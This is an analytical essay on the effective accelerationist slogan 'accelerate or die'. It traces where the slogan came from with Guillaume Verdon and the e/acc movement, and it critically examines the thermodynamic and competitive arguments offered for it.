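# "Accelerate or Die": The Effective Accelerationist Slogan and Its Grow-or-Perish Argument

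## What the slogan says and where it has appeared

"Accelerate or die" is a slogan of effective accelerationism, a loose movement that began on Twitter in 2022 and whose followers want technology, especially artificial intelligence, to advance as fast as possible. They shorten the name to e/acc, pronounced "ee-ack". The slogan means that a civilization that slows its technological progress will decline or perish, and people mostly use it in response to proposals to pause or regulate AI.

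Its chief promoter is Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who co-founded e/acc under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, a play on the name of Amazon's founder. Verdon worked on quantum computing at Google and now runs Extropic, a start-up that is trying to build far more energy-efficient hardware for AI. Forbes revealed his identity in December 2023. According to Fortune (2023), he and his allies believe that the only ethically justifiable course is to push technology forward almost regardless of the consequences.

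### Effective accelerationism and its quarrel with effective altruism

Verdon tweeted "Introducing effective accelerationism" in May 2022, an announcement he later admitted was a bit of a "shitpost", according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The movement had grown out of audio chats on Twitter. diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023) transcribes an early 2023 conversation in which the founders described those chats with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and others. Five or ten people, sometimes twenty, would talk at three or four in the morning about where civilization was heading, and they bonded over their contempt for AI safety and effective altruism. One of them coined "e/acc" as a joke at the altruists' expense.

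Effective altruism is an older movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good. It started with charitable giving. Kevin Roose explains in *The Automation Race* that it has turned in recent years to AI safety and to the idea that powerful AI could destroy humanity if nobody restrains it. Supporters of e/acc think that AI's benefits far outweigh its harms and that nobody should obstruct it. Roose also says e/acc draws on the British philosopher Nick Land, who wrote that capitalism and AI would eventually carry technology beyond anyone's ability to contain it.

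The two camps also disagree about what is good. The physicist Steve Hsu interviewed Verdon in 2026 for a documentary film. In that interview, *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, Verdon complained that effective altruists want to maximize pleasure and minimize suffering, though he granted that he didn't know whether all of them do. He would rather maximize the energy that civilization captures and uses, and measure progress on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by how much power they use. He says he gets this goal from thermodynamics.

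Much of the quarrel is plain hostility. Io Dodds reports in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future* that Verdon has repeatedly called effective altruism a "death cult". Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Dodds that e/acc comforts researchers with enormous salaries who want to feel like heroes. The philosopher Émile Torres, who dislikes both movements, called the quarrel a family dispute.

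Writers disagree about how much of a movement e/acc is. Mike Solana called it a funny, pro-technology meme. Mowshowitz (2023), in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, replied that people do not write manifestos for memes or declare loyalty to them in their bios. He also notes that Verdon speaks for only some of e/acc's adherents. He thinks Verdon would accept human extinction for the sake of growth, and cites surveys in which perhaps 15% of those with "e/acc" in their profiles said they agreed with that position. The founders deny that they oppose AI safety work. The New Atlantis quotes Bayeslord, the pseudonymous co-founder, as saying that "reliability engineering is valuable work".

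The founders were vague partly by choice, and a three-word slogan suits that approach. Bayeslord said in the 2023 conversation that they were busy and didn't want to write 50,000-word rebuttals, so they published bare principles and let sympathizers fill in the rest. They found that this gave critics less to attack.

### The documented uses

The idea predates any dated use of the slogan. In July 2022 Verdon and Bayeslord published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a long list of short points. Verdon told Hsu that he wrote it during his last two weeks of vacation before founding Extropic. *Notes* warns near the end that keeping humanity in a "static equilibrium" is "a recipe for catastrophic failure" and would throw away huge potential benefits. An earlier point is that over long enough periods an adaptive system will outperform a static one. These two points cover most of the slogan's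 content, but the phrase "accelerate or die" does not appear in the list.

Two lines by Verdon come close to the slogan. He wrote, "Acceleration or death are the only two options," and urged readers not to be "on the side of death". Dodds quoted this in February 2024 without saying when or where Verdon wrote it. In a remark about politics, Verdon said that the old culture war was between left and right, and that now "acceleration is the only option, degrowth is death". The New Atlantis gives no date for this remark either.

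The earliest dated appearance of the exact words is on a banner on the wall of a San Francisco nightclub. On Monday, November 6, 2023, a few hours after OpenAI's first developer conference, several hundred people attended a party there called "Keep AI Open". Roose saw the big "Accelerate or Die" banner and another sign that showed a diagram of a neural network with the words "Come and Take It". Verdon's company, Extropic, co-sponsored the party.

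The musician Grimes, who played a DJ set, told the crowd, "I disagree with the sentiment of this party," and added that people needed to find safer ways to handle AI. The Fader's *Grimes DJs at a “Keep AI open” party but says she disagrees* cites a local reporter's count that only seven of the 300 or more guests were dancing, which makes the party sound less glamorous than it does in Roose's column.

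Outsiders then began using the phrase as a label for the movement. The Spanish newspaper El País used it in the headline of Daniel Soufi's article about the movement, published on January 6, 2024. In a podcast episode titled *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, host Joe Lonsdale presented e/acc as an antidote to decades of dystopian science fiction. Hsu also used the phrase as the title of a chapter in his interview.

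Nobody has established who coined the phrase or which post on X used it first. The earliest recorded use is the banner at the party, but an earlier post may well exist. Verdon says he can put out a hundred tweets in a day, and organizers don't usually print a banner with a line that none of their guests would recognize.

Andreessen had made a similar claim three weeks before the party, in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. The manifesto says that societies, "like sharks, grow or die", and argues that stagnation leads to zero-sum thinking, infighting and eventually collapse. Andreessen knew of e/acc by then, since the manifesto lists Beff Jezos and Bayeslord among its "patron saints". The evidence does not show whether he took the line from them, the banner's makers took theirs from him, or neither. The US Air Force used a similar motto, "Accelerate Change or Lose", in 2020,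 but nothing connects it to e/acc.

### Verdon's explanation

Verdon gives his fullest account of the slogan in the interview with Hsu. The episode is undated but was very likely recorded in June 2026. The two men were at Manifest, a conference in Berkeley, and Verdon mentions a dispute in the news that week between the AI company Anthropic and the US government over the models Fable and Mythos. According to an October 2026 Lawfare article on the licensing of AI models, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on June 12, and they came back on July 1.

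Verdon used the slogan in reply to Hsu, who had described a future that mixed genetically engineered humans, uploaded minds and pure machine intelligences. Hsu said some people might accept all of that and still veto any future in which "the little ape-like thing" goes away. Verdon answered that every bit of information is fighting for its own persistence, and that "my message has always been to accelerate or die". Either you maximize your speed of progress, he said, "or you die out". He added that genes and ideas would keep drifting even if people shut down every machine, so nobody can preserve things as they are.

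This isn't much comfort to the person Hsu had in mind. A little earlier, Verdon had said that humans can stay biological and static, and slowly die out; change their genes quickly, perhaps with guidance from machines; or merge with the machines. On this account, even acceleration doesn't help someone who wants human beings to carry on more or less as they are, because only what they are willing to turn into will survive.

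Verdon also told the filmmakers that Beff Jezos was an "instrumental character". He reasoned that Twitter's algorithm rewarded both violent agreement and violent disagreement, so opinion on any subject would gather at two extremes. The Bay Area already had a cautious extreme, and he set out to create the opposite one, even if his own opinions lay somewhere along the spectrum. Long, careful posts got few views and short ones got many, and he saw the contest as "a memetic war for real estate in people's minds", with government policy following opinion. He conceded that the resulting tone is "not great for nuanced arguments". In the 2023 conversation, he had said that the founders designed e/acc as a "memetic warfare weapon of positivity" because friends of his had become depressed about the future.

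Based on the interview, I think the slogan is more than a provocation and is meant seriously enough to analyze.

 

Verdon said he was happy to make nuanced arguments in podcasts and other long formats. He repeated the slogan in a long format and defended it as "the reality" of how life got here, so readers can fairly treat it as his actual position.

### Four meanings of "die"

People who use the slogan mean at least four different things by "die", and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

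Sometimes "die" means losing to rivals. Hsu suggested to Verdon that those who don't accelerate will lose out to those who do, and illustrated this with a world divided into a cautious region and a fast one. Verdon agreed: "You just get faded out, right?" He compared slow societies to old, centrally managed companies, which look stable for a while and then wither as newer firms overtake them. Later he said that some people will refuse to climb the Kardashev scale and others will "leave them behind", and he called that the choice "to accelerate or die". The 2022 *Notes* makes a similar point, that adaptive systems outperform static ones. "Die" is a strong word for this, since a country whose share of the world economy shrinks can still be richer and more populous than before.

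"Die" is literal when the threat is a hazard that better technology would have averted, and this argument needs no rival. Verdon asked Hsu to imagine two versions of Earth, one that keeps accelerating and one under a world government that has stifled progress. Eventually the solar system's path through the galaxy brings more asteroids. The first Earth can protect itself, but the second is wiped out because its people had persuaded themselves that asteroids weren't a problem. "Acceleration or death are the only two options" also fits here, at least as Dodds presents it, directly after the claim that delay would confine humanity to one fragile planet. The warning about "static equilibrium" could belong here or with the argument about rivals. Andreessen's comparison to sharks is similar, except that his stagnant society falls apart from within.

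These two meanings are hard to reconcile. Verdon told Hsu that nobody has the power to stop progress. If so, only people who opt out can "die", while everyone else carries on. But the asteroid story requires a government that stops everyone.

"Die" can also mean the end of a lineage, which Verdon turned to immediately after stating the slogan. He argued that optimists who build useful technology earn money and status, which makes them more likely to pass on their genes and ideas. Retreating to a bunker out of pessimism, by contrast, is "selecting yourself out of the gene pool and the culture pool". In this sense the slogan is advice to a person, family or company, and a whole civilization could ignore it without anybody dying early. Verdon offered no data on who actually has more children. Hsu joked that people who refuse to accelerate "can always join the Amish", but the Amish are a difficulty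 for Verdon's argument because they reject a good deal of modern technology and are known for their large families.

Finally, people may die waiting for cures. Andreessen makes the harshest version of this argument in his manifesto, where he calls a death "a form of murder" if AI could have prevented it and someone prevented the AI from existing. Verdon also expects AI to save and lengthen lives, though he did not use that to explain the slogan in the interview. Individual patients could die this way even in a country that was growing faster than all its rivals.

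"Degrowth is death" and the banner in the nightclub come with no reasons attached, and they are compatible with all four.

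## The argument from thermodynamics

The nightclub banner came without reasons, but Verdon and Bayeslord had published theirs sixteen months earlier. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* runs in one chain from the origin of life to the regulation of technology. Without the jargon, the argument goes like this:

1. Matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more energy from its surroundings. The founders call this "dissipative adaptation" and take the idea from the physicist Jeremy England.
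2. The universe therefore "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy (roughly, energy too spread out to be of use).
3. Life, intelligence and capitalism are all instances of this process.
4. People should speed the process up, and so follow the "will of the universe".
5. Smarter civilizations that capture more energy will win out, and whatever resists the process will lose.

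In the founders' account of the third premise, living things replicate because more bodies use up free energy faster. Intelligence has the same effect on a shorter timescale, since it lets an organism spot patterns that lead to resources. The founders call states and companies "meta-organisms" made of many people, and they count capitalism as a form of intelligence because it moves resources toward the meta-organisms that are useful to civilization as a whole.

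All of this depends on the physics in the first two premises. Without it, what remains is a fairly ordinary case for free markets.

### England's bound on self-replication

England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, asked how much heat a thing must give off when it copies itself. He started from the fact that copying is very hard to undo. One bacterium readily becomes two, but nobody has ever seen two become one plus the food that the other was made of. Statistical physics doesn't strictly rule this out. It only makes it absurdly improbable, and it relates the improbability to the heat released: the more heat a change gives off, the less likely the change is to run backwards. The physicist Gavin Crooks had established this relation for individual microscopic paths. England averaged it over all the paths between two large-scale conditions, such as "one bacterium" and "two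 bacteria". For a simple replicator, he got:

Δq/T + Δs ≥ ln(g/δ)

Here Δq is the heat given off in making one copy, and T is the temperature of the surroundings, in units that make the ratio a pure number. Δs is the change in internal entropy when raw ingredients become a copy. Each replicator makes copies at rate g, and a copy falls back into the exact ingredients it came from at rate δ. The left side is the total entropy produced by making one copy. If g is a thousand times δ, that total must be at least ln(1000), or about 6.9.

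England also used the formula to find the fastest possible net growth rate for a given δ, which is δ(e^(Δq/T + Δs) − 1). This maximum rises exponentially with dissipation, which is the paper's most helpful result for e/acc. England wrote that, other things equal, a replicator that dissipates more heat "has the potential to grow accordingly faster".

But a ceiling on growth is different from growth, as England's own example shows. He compared the bound with measurements of *E. coli*, a gut bacterium that can divide every 20 minutes. To estimate how unlikely the reverse process is, he worked out the odds that all 1.6 billion or so peptide bonds in a cell would break within one division time, when a single bond typically lasts about 600 years. This gave a minimum of about 42 units of heat per bond. Real cells give off about 220, which is less than six times the minimum. (The figure depends a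 good deal on how one models the disintegration: in a preprint, England's *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (2012), it was less than three times.)

England was impressed by the bacterium's efficiency, but added that thermodynamics might allow *E. coli* to grow "dramatically faster" while giving off the same amount of heat. Its growth is more likely limited by the speed of particular chemical steps, such as building proteins. A mutant that only wasted more heat would have a higher thermodynamic limit on its growth rate, but there would be no reason to expect it to grow faster.

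England's comparison of RNA and DNA is even less helpful to e/acc. An RNA molecule that copies itself in an hour and lasts about four years must release at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole, and the real reaction releases about 10. DNA lasts roughly 30 million years, so to copy itself as quickly it would have to release at least 16, more than the reaction can supply. Because RNA falls apart more easily, it can grow at a rate that DNA can't match. England noted that the bound limits only the ratio of the growth rate g to the decay rate δ, so a replicator that releases a fixed amount of heat can in principle grow arbitrarily fast, provided it is fragile enough.

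Even England's bound on replicator growth is now in dispute. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, objects to the way England treats decay. Suppose a molecule X copies itself from an ingredient A, so that X + A becomes 2X. The reverse reaction requires two X's to meet, so its rate rises with the square of the population, but England's formula requires the rate to rise in proportion to the population. One could add a reaction in which each X turns back into A by itself, but if that were the main way X disappeared, A would also mostly turn into X by itself, and X would no longer be replicating in any interesting sense.

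Real organisms avoid the problem because they die and leave waste, and hardly ever turn back into their food. Copying and dying are then separate processes, and Kolchinsky argues that no general law connects their rates. *E. coli* die at a rate of about 5 in 10,000 per generation. With that number for δ, the bound requires a cell to produce at least 7.6 units of entropy when it divides. England estimates that a cell actually produces about 330 billion, so the bound is too loose to be useful to biologists.

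None of this affects the general relation between heat and irreversibility, which *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015) rederived from deterministic instead of random dynamics. Kolchinsky also accepts that relation. The problem is only in deriving growth rates from it, and neither physicist's reading requires the replicator that dissipates most to win.

### Dissipative adaptation

The founders appeal by name to dissipative adaptation, a broader hypothesis than the bound. The LessWrong post *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* traces their version to *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014), by England and colleagues.

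When an outside force keeps shaking a jumble of particles, they shift from one arrangement to another, and occasionally an arrangement absorbs an unusual amount of energy from the shaking. That energy carries the particles over a barrier into a new arrangement, then escapes as heat. The particles could go back only if the heat returned, which almost never happens, so the change lasts. After many such changes, the particles may be in arrangements that look designed for that particular force. This can happen without anything replicating. Where the particles do form replicators, England and his colleagues wrote, the thermodynamic and Darwinian accounts of adaptation "become one and the same".

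This lovely idea may well be part of the explanation of how life began, but it concerns how much energy matter absorbed and shed on the way to its present form. The e/acc premise is a different claim, about how much energy matter will capture in the future. A structure could absorb a great deal of energy while forming and then use very little.

In a 2015 article, seven years before e/acc existed, England himself warned that the hypothesis should seem "too simple an idea to be true". One reason he gave was that rare paths that dissipate much less than average can upset the calculation. A commenter on *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* quotes the article.

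Later theoretical work has given the hypothesis some support. *Quantum dissipative adaptation* (2021) tested it in a model quantum system with three energy levels and found that the best-adapted state was the one with a history of absorbing the most work and then shedding the most heat. However, the title of *Emergence of energy-avoiding and energy-seeking behaviours in nonequilibrium dissipative quantum systems* (2022) indicates that models of this sort can also produce energy-avoiding behavior. A three-level quantum system is also very different from the world economy.

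### From molecules to civilizations

England's equations compare the likelihood of a change with the likelihood of its reversal. If going from A to B releases a lot of heat, then going from B back to A is very unlikely. The founders need to compare two different futures, B, where a civilization captures a great deal of energy, and C, where it captures less, and the equations don't do this. Going from A to B and going from A to C might both be practically irreversible, and which one happens depends on the routes available and the obstacles along each.

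Thermodynamics also leaves the speed of a change open. It determines which changes are possible and which way they run, but a possible change may take a second or a billion years. Burning a library's books would release a lot of free energy, and the second law allows it, yet books sit on shelves for centuries. Coal and oil stayed underground for far longer.

Natural selection also doesn't simply reward the biggest consumer of energy. *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019), a review of the tiny machines inside cells, treats both avoiding dissipation and using it well as goals of good design, since selection should favor machines that perform well. Verdon's company is itself trying to sell hardware that does more computing with less energy. He could answer that people will use the saved energy for even more computing, and perhaps they will, but that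 is a prediction about how customers will behave.

Some recent papers try to fill the gap with a stronger law. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) starts from the principle that nature takes whichever available path uses up free energy fastest, and concludes that climbing the Kardashev scale is "not optional or cultural". *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) asks whether computing should stop growing because it could overload the biosphere, and answers with "an unequivocal no", arguing that growth is a physical imperative.

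The second law implies only that total entropy doesn't fall. The principle that it must rise as fast as possible is an additional hypothesis, and e/acc would have a much better argument if that principle were a law on a par with the second law. The books on the shelf are a problem for it unless its defenders say that fire wasn't an "available" path. But then they can also say that growth wasn't available to a civilization whose laws or customs prevent it.

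### A worked example on the Kardashev scale

The Kardashev scale, Verdon's preferred measure of progress, shows how little the physics settles. The astronomer Carl Sagan turned the scale into a formula:

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

P is the power a civilization uses, in watts. A Type I civilization, with K = 1, uses 10^16 watts, and each increase of 1 in K corresponds to ten billion times as much power. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts, which gives a K of 0.73.

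To reach Type I, we would need 500 times as much power. That would take about 310 years at 2% annual growth and about 210 years at 3%. Both paths obey the laws of thermodynamics and reach the same level, as does a path with a ten-year pause, which arrives ten years later. A person might have good reasons to prefer the faster path, such as cheaper goods or earlier cures, but those reasons don't come from thermodynamics.

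A civilization that generated 10^16 watts on the ground, from fusion for example, would have a serious heat problem. Spread over the Earth's surface, that much power comes to about 20 watts per square meter, roughly five times the heating effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Verdon's answer is to move much of the computing into a swarm of satellites around the sun.

### From a tendency to a duty

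Even if the physics were right, and matter did tend toward ever greater capture of energy, it wouldn't follow that anyone should help. Thermodynamics also favors the rusting of iron in damp air, and people paint bridges to prevent it. David Hume made the general point in the eighteenth century that you can't derive what *ought* to be from facts about what *is* unless you add a premise about what is good.

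The added premise can't be that dissipation itself is good. A forest fire dissipates free energy much faster than the forest does, but the founders don't favor forest fires. They want civilization to capture energy and use it to maintain itself and grow. That goal is more attractive, but it isn't the one premise 2 attributes to the universe.

Verdon gave a reply in his 2026 interview with Hsu. He takes persistence as the basic good because it is objective. One can ask how much energy a life form uses to maintain its state and how long it lasts. He regards pleasure and pain as only noisy, biased signals of persistence. Pain signals that you might die, and heartbreak signals that you have become less likely to pass on your genes. He would rather aim at persistence directly, since slot machines and drugs can falsely trigger these signals. He compares critics who find this view insufficiently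 human-centered to the people who yelled at Galileo.

The point about slot machines is a fair objection to the view that only pleasure matters. The other arguments are much weaker. Evolution may explain why we feel pain, but that doesn't mean pain matters only as a warning. If pain mattered only as a warning, a patient whose operation was certain to succeed would have no reason to want an anesthetic. Being measurable doesn't make something good either. Body weight is measurable, but that gives us no reason to maximize it. Galileo's discoveries changed what people believed about the Earth's position, but they didn't establish what people should value.

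Persistence also doesn't obviously favor speed. Horseshoe crabs have looked much the same for hundreds of millions of years. Someone who wanted civilization to last as long as possible might go very slowly with a technology that could end it. Whether they should depends on the dangers of moving slowly and of moving quickly, which thermodynamics doesn't help us compare.

Another attempt to close the gap between "is" and "ought" appears in an X thread, reposted under the title *For people who don’t want to go to twitter, heres the thread*. The thread argues that our values come from our culture, that cultures compete, and that the values that survive will be those that make their followers grow in number, so "is" and "ought" converge in the end. At best, this predicts which values will be common. Conquering empires have spread their values successfully, but few people now think that made the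 conquests right.

Verdon hopes to make the case more carefully. He said in the interview that he had teamed up with researchers from the school of Karl Friston, a neuroscientist known for his "free energy principle", and that papers were on the way. They will have to deal with two different meanings of "free energy". Friston's is a statistical quantity, roughly a measure of how badly an organism's model fits what it senses, and in his theory organisms keep it low. Verdon wants civilization to capture as much thermodynamic free energy as it can. The two may be connected, but better mathematics won't by itself supply the missing premise about what is good.

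### Campaigning for the inevitable

Verdon also said in the interview that nobody has the power to stop progress, and that anything that can happen will happen. Yet he puts a great deal of effort into urging people not to stop it, which would be unnecessary if nobody could.

He explains that people can still choose not to harm themselves or "cause unnecessary suffering on the way there". This is sensible, but it turns "accelerate or die" into advice about reducing suffering on the way to an unavoidable outcome. It also treats suffering as a reason to act, minutes after he had said that suffering isn't objective from the standpoint of physics.

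He might retreat to the claim that some civilization somewhere will climb the scale, whatever we do. That could be true, but it would leave open whether ours climbs, stalls or destroys itself.

The best defense of urging people toward an inevitable outcome is that persuasion can be part of what brings it about. A coach can sincerely believe that her team will win and still shout at the players, because her shouting is part of why they will. But the people who want to slow AI down are physical systems too, produced by the same process of adaptation. Their arguments are part of the universe just as Verdon's are, so if they prevail, then by this reasoning thermodynamics favored slowing down.

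## The argument from competition, and what happened to societies that slowed down

Verdon also has an argument from natural selection that slow societies lose. It doesn't depend on thermodynamics, and it is easier to follow and more plausible. He argues that societies compete for people, money and territory. Nobody knows in advance which technologies and institutions will work best, so the societies that try the most options find the good ones soonest, and the rest get "faded out".

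He puts this in terms of variance, meaning both the spread of differences in a population and the range of things a society tries. In the interview with Hsu, he accused people who fear AI of "trying to kill variance" so that they can feel in control. He said a free market sends many explorers into the landscape of ideas, while even the cleverest central planner can take only so many samples of the world. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* adds that regulators rely on crude models of a chaotic system, and that information degrades as it travels up a hierarchy.

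Much of this is right, and it helps explain why central planning did so badly in the twentieth century. But it supports letting people experiment, and much more would be needed to show that societies must accelerate or die.

### Fisher's theorem

Verdon connects variance with progress by citing the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In the founders' wording, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. Fitness here is roughly the number of offspring an organism leaves.

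Suppose that half the microbes in a dish leave 1.1 offspring each, the other half leave 0.9, and offspring reproduce at the same rate as their parents. The average fitness, or number of offspring, is 1.0, and the variance (the average squared distance from that average) is 0.01. In the next generation the fitter type makes up 55% of the population, so average fitness is 0.55 × 1.1 + 0.45 × 0.9 = 1.01, a rise equal to the variance. If the two types leave 1.2 and 0.8 offspring, the variance is 0.04 and the average rises by 0.04. If every microbe leaves one offspring, the variance is zero and the average stays at 1.0.

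That seems to be just what Verdon's argument needs, but variance isn't good in itself. If a tenth of the microbes in the dish where each leaves one offspring acquire a mutation that halves their fitness, the average fitness drops to 0.95. The mutation also creates variance, so the average rises to about 0.97 in the next generation. This rapid improvement comes entirely from removing the harmful mutation.

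The theorem also covers only improvement from selection among inherited differences. If the microbes that left 1.1 offspring did so only because they landed on a richer patch of the dish, their offspring wouldn't inherit the advantage. And if the environment gets worse, average fitness can fall even while selection works as well as ever. Verdon wants variance mainly because the world keeps changing. That's sensible, since a varied population is more likely to include someone who can cope with a new disease, but Fisher's theorem doesn't show that variance protects a population against change.

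Hsu suggested that a worried critic would want as much variance as possible while keeping the risk of disaster for humans as low as possible. Verdon said that you can't make that trade, because disruptive innovation comes from rare, extreme events, and a system that is too rigid will eventually break. But people make that trade routinely. Aviation regulators, for example, allow test flights but don't let airlines carry passengers in untested planes. Likewise, when a mutant fails in evolution, the rest of the population usually survives. The case for variance is strong when failures are contained like this, but much weaker when one failure could kill the whole population.

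### From microbes to countries

Selection can work on societies as it does on microbes only if there are many societies, they pass on their traits, and the unsuccessful ones disappear. Countries meet these conditions badly. There are only about 200 of them, they don't have offspring, and a new government can change a country's policies in a year. Countries also copy each other, so policies that work in one can spread to slower ones without the slower ones having to disappear.

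The argument fits companies better. Huge numbers of them start and fail every year, and when one goes bankrupt its employees can look for other jobs. Verdon acknowledged in the Hsu interview that there can't be selective pressure "at a country scale" because it would devastate the people who live there, and he thinks this is why governments adapt so slowly. *Notes* suggests an "archipelago of network states" with different systems of government that would compete for members and capital. People could leave a failing state, so it could fail without killing anyone. But this proposal is meant to create the kind of selection that the slogan assumes already exists.

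Selection also uses up variance. Once the microbes that leave 0.9 offspring have died out, all the survivors leave 1.1, and improvement stops. If slow societies did die, the world would lose some of the variety that Verdon values, so anyone who values variance has a reason to welcome a few cautious countries.

### Two regions, one fast and one slow

Hsu predicted that the cautious region in his divided world would become irrelevant, but he gave no numbers. As an illustration, suppose the two economies start at the same size, and the fast one grows by 3% a year and the slow one by 1%.

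| Years | Slow region (start = 1) | Fast region (start = 1) | Slow region's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 50 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 27% |
| 100 | 2.7 | 19.2 | 12% |
| 200 | 7.3 | 369 | 2% |

After a century the slow region has lost three quarters of its share, so Hsu is right that it matters much less. But its economy is also 2.7 times as large as when it started. People can live comfortably through this kind of relative decline. The economist Angus Maddison estimated that Britain's share of the world economy fell from about 9% in 1870 to about 3% in 2003, while the average Briton became nearly seven times as rich.

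A temporary stop reduces a region's share much less than permanently slow growth does. If the slow region doesn't grow at all for ten years and then matches its rival's 3% growth, it ends the century with a share of 43%, and keeps that share for as long as the two grow at the same rate. This assumes that being ahead doesn't make the fast region grow faster. If it does, as some people expect once AI improves AI, the gap would keep widening.

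Relative decline leads to death only if something else follows, most obviously conquest. After a century the fast economy is seven times as large, so by spending 2% of its income on its army it can match a slow region that spends 14%. Whether it would attack depends on alliances, nuclear weapons and what it wants. Canada remains independent although its economy is less than a tenth the size of the United States economy. The slow region might also come to depend on its rival for computer chips or medicines and have to accept the rival's terms, or its most ambitious young people might leave.

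Verdon told Hsu that the greatest danger is a huge gap in AI capabilities, because the stronger party could predict the weaker one well enough to control it. This is a serious worry, and the best reason to think that a society that falls behind could become something like "dead" rather than just "irrelevant". Verdon wants to prevent such a gap by spreading AI as widely as possible, partly through open-source models. But the better this works, the less a slow region loses by being slow, since it can use what the fast region invents.

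### The city model

A society might also die without any rival. The published model closest to the slogan comes from Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*. The team, which included the physicist Geoffrey West, collected data on cities in the United States, Europe and China and compared various quantities with population. They fitted the formula

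Y = Y₀N^β

where N is the population, Y is the quantity in question, Y₀ is a constant and β says how fast Y rises with N. For gasoline stations in the US, β was 0.77, so a city twice as big had only about 70% more of them. For new patents it was 1.27, so a city twice as big had about 2.4 times as many. Wages and economic output also had exponents above 1, and so did serious crime.

Bettencourt and colleagues then assumed that a city spends its resources on maintaining the people it has, at a cost R per person per unit of time, and on adding new ones, at a cost E each. This gives a growth equation:

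dN/dt = (Y₀/E)N^β − (R/E)N

The city's growth depends on β. If β is below 1, upkeep eventually absorbs everything the city produces, and the population levels off. If β equals 1, growth is exponential. If β is above 1 and the city is large enough to cover its upkeep, each doubling takes less time than the one before. For example, with β = 1.15 and no upkeep, if the first doubling takes 20 years, the next takes 18 and the one after that 16. The infinite series of doubling times adds up to about 200 years, so the equation predicts an infinite population on a definite date.

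No real city reaches that point, because it runs short of resources first. The model then predicts stagnation and collapse, unless a major innovation changes the constants and starts a new period of growth. Each new period starts with a bigger city, so the next deadline comes sooner. Bettencourt and colleagues estimated that a city of one million has about 50 years until the deadline, which works out at about 35 years for a city of ten million. They also found that New York's population had grown in successively shorter bursts, with brief slowdowns in between. They thought the same "accelerating treadmill" very likely applied to companies and other organizations.

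This sounds a lot like "accelerate or die", but if the model is right, the threat applies only to a society whose growth feeds on itself. A society with β below 1 would stop growing and stay at its maximum size.

Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, drew the opposite lesson from the same equation. They suggested that the internet may be turning the world into one giant city, whose deadlines will eventually arrive faster than anyone can innovate. With exponents like those of today's cities, a civilization could in theory last forever if it never missed a deadline. With an exponent above 2, which they speculated that interactions between AI systems might produce, it would fail even if it met every deadline, because the deadlines would get closer together and converge on a finite date. They argued that a civilization can survive by noticing the problem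 in time and giving up unbounded growth. They offered this as a possible reason why nobody has seen aliens high on the Kardashev scale, since civilizations would either burn out or stop trying to expand.

Wong and Bartlett admitted that there is no evidence for this yet. Their examples of societies changing course include the ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the cut in the world's nuclear warheads from over 70,000 to under 14,000, and the moratorium on commercial whaling. These are good examples of people stopping one dangerous thing, but the world economy kept growing through all of them, so they don't show that anyone has to give up growth. Bhutan, which pursues "Gross National Happiness" instead of output, comes closer, but they conceded that it may be a special case.

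Both lessons depend on an equation that is now in considerable doubt. *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies* (Shalizi 2011) reanalyzed output in 366 American metropolitan areas. City size seemed to explain 96% of the variation in total output, but the figure would have been 94% even if size had no effect on output per person, because cities with more people produce more in total. Size explained only about a quarter of the variation in output per person, and several other curves fitted as well as the equation did. Among the 133 cities with full data, the effect of size disappeared once Shalizi allowed for how much of each city's economy came from four specialized industries, such as finance.

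Another problem is that the equation takes an exponent that describes many cities at one moment and uses it to predict how a single city will change over time. In *Cross-sectional Urban Scaling Fails in Predicting Temporal Growth of Cities*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2019) checked this with data on 275 Chinese cities from 2000 to 2016. The exponent for economic output averaged 1.14 across cities, but within individual cities over time it averaged 3.18 and varied widely. In *The growth equation of cities*, Verbavatz and Barthelemy (2020) used data from four countries to propose a rival equation in which rare but large waves of migration between cities dominate growth. Tan (2016) extended the original model in *A Generalized Population Dynamics Model of a City* and found several stable population levels at which a city could settle, so a poor economy might hold a city back without destroying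 it.

Societies may still be on some sort of treadmill, but this equation is weak evidence for it. Extending the argument from cities to civilizations takes another leap, as Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024) point out in *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*. Societies further back on the curve can learn from the mistakes of those ahead, and national governments have powers that cities lack. Jackson and Criado-Perez think some civilizations could keep climbing the Kardashev scale. They also think humanity benefits from having countries that govern themselves differently. This is Verdon's point about variance, except that they count the slow countries as useful too.

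### The historical record

In a 2011 study of 41 ancient empires, Samuel Arbesman found that they lasted about 220 years on average, and that an old empire was about as likely to fall in any given year as a young one. In a 2023 study of 324 premodern states, Marten Scheffer and colleagues found instead that a state's risk of falling rose for roughly its first two centuries and then leveled off. Neither study compared fast innovators with slow ones, so neither tests the slogan's claim that slowing down is fatal.

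A people also usually outlives its state. Jackson and Criado-Perez argue that the famous collapses were local, and that the surrounding civilization survived by reorganizing. Drought, floods and invasion brought down Angkor, the capital of the Khmer Empire, but the Thai kingdoms adopted its religion and architecture. The eastern half of the Roman Empire flourished after the western half fell. They are perhaps too optimistic, since many people die in such reorganizations. Still, they're right that human civilization as a whole has never collapsed, so nobody can point to a case where it slowed down and perished.

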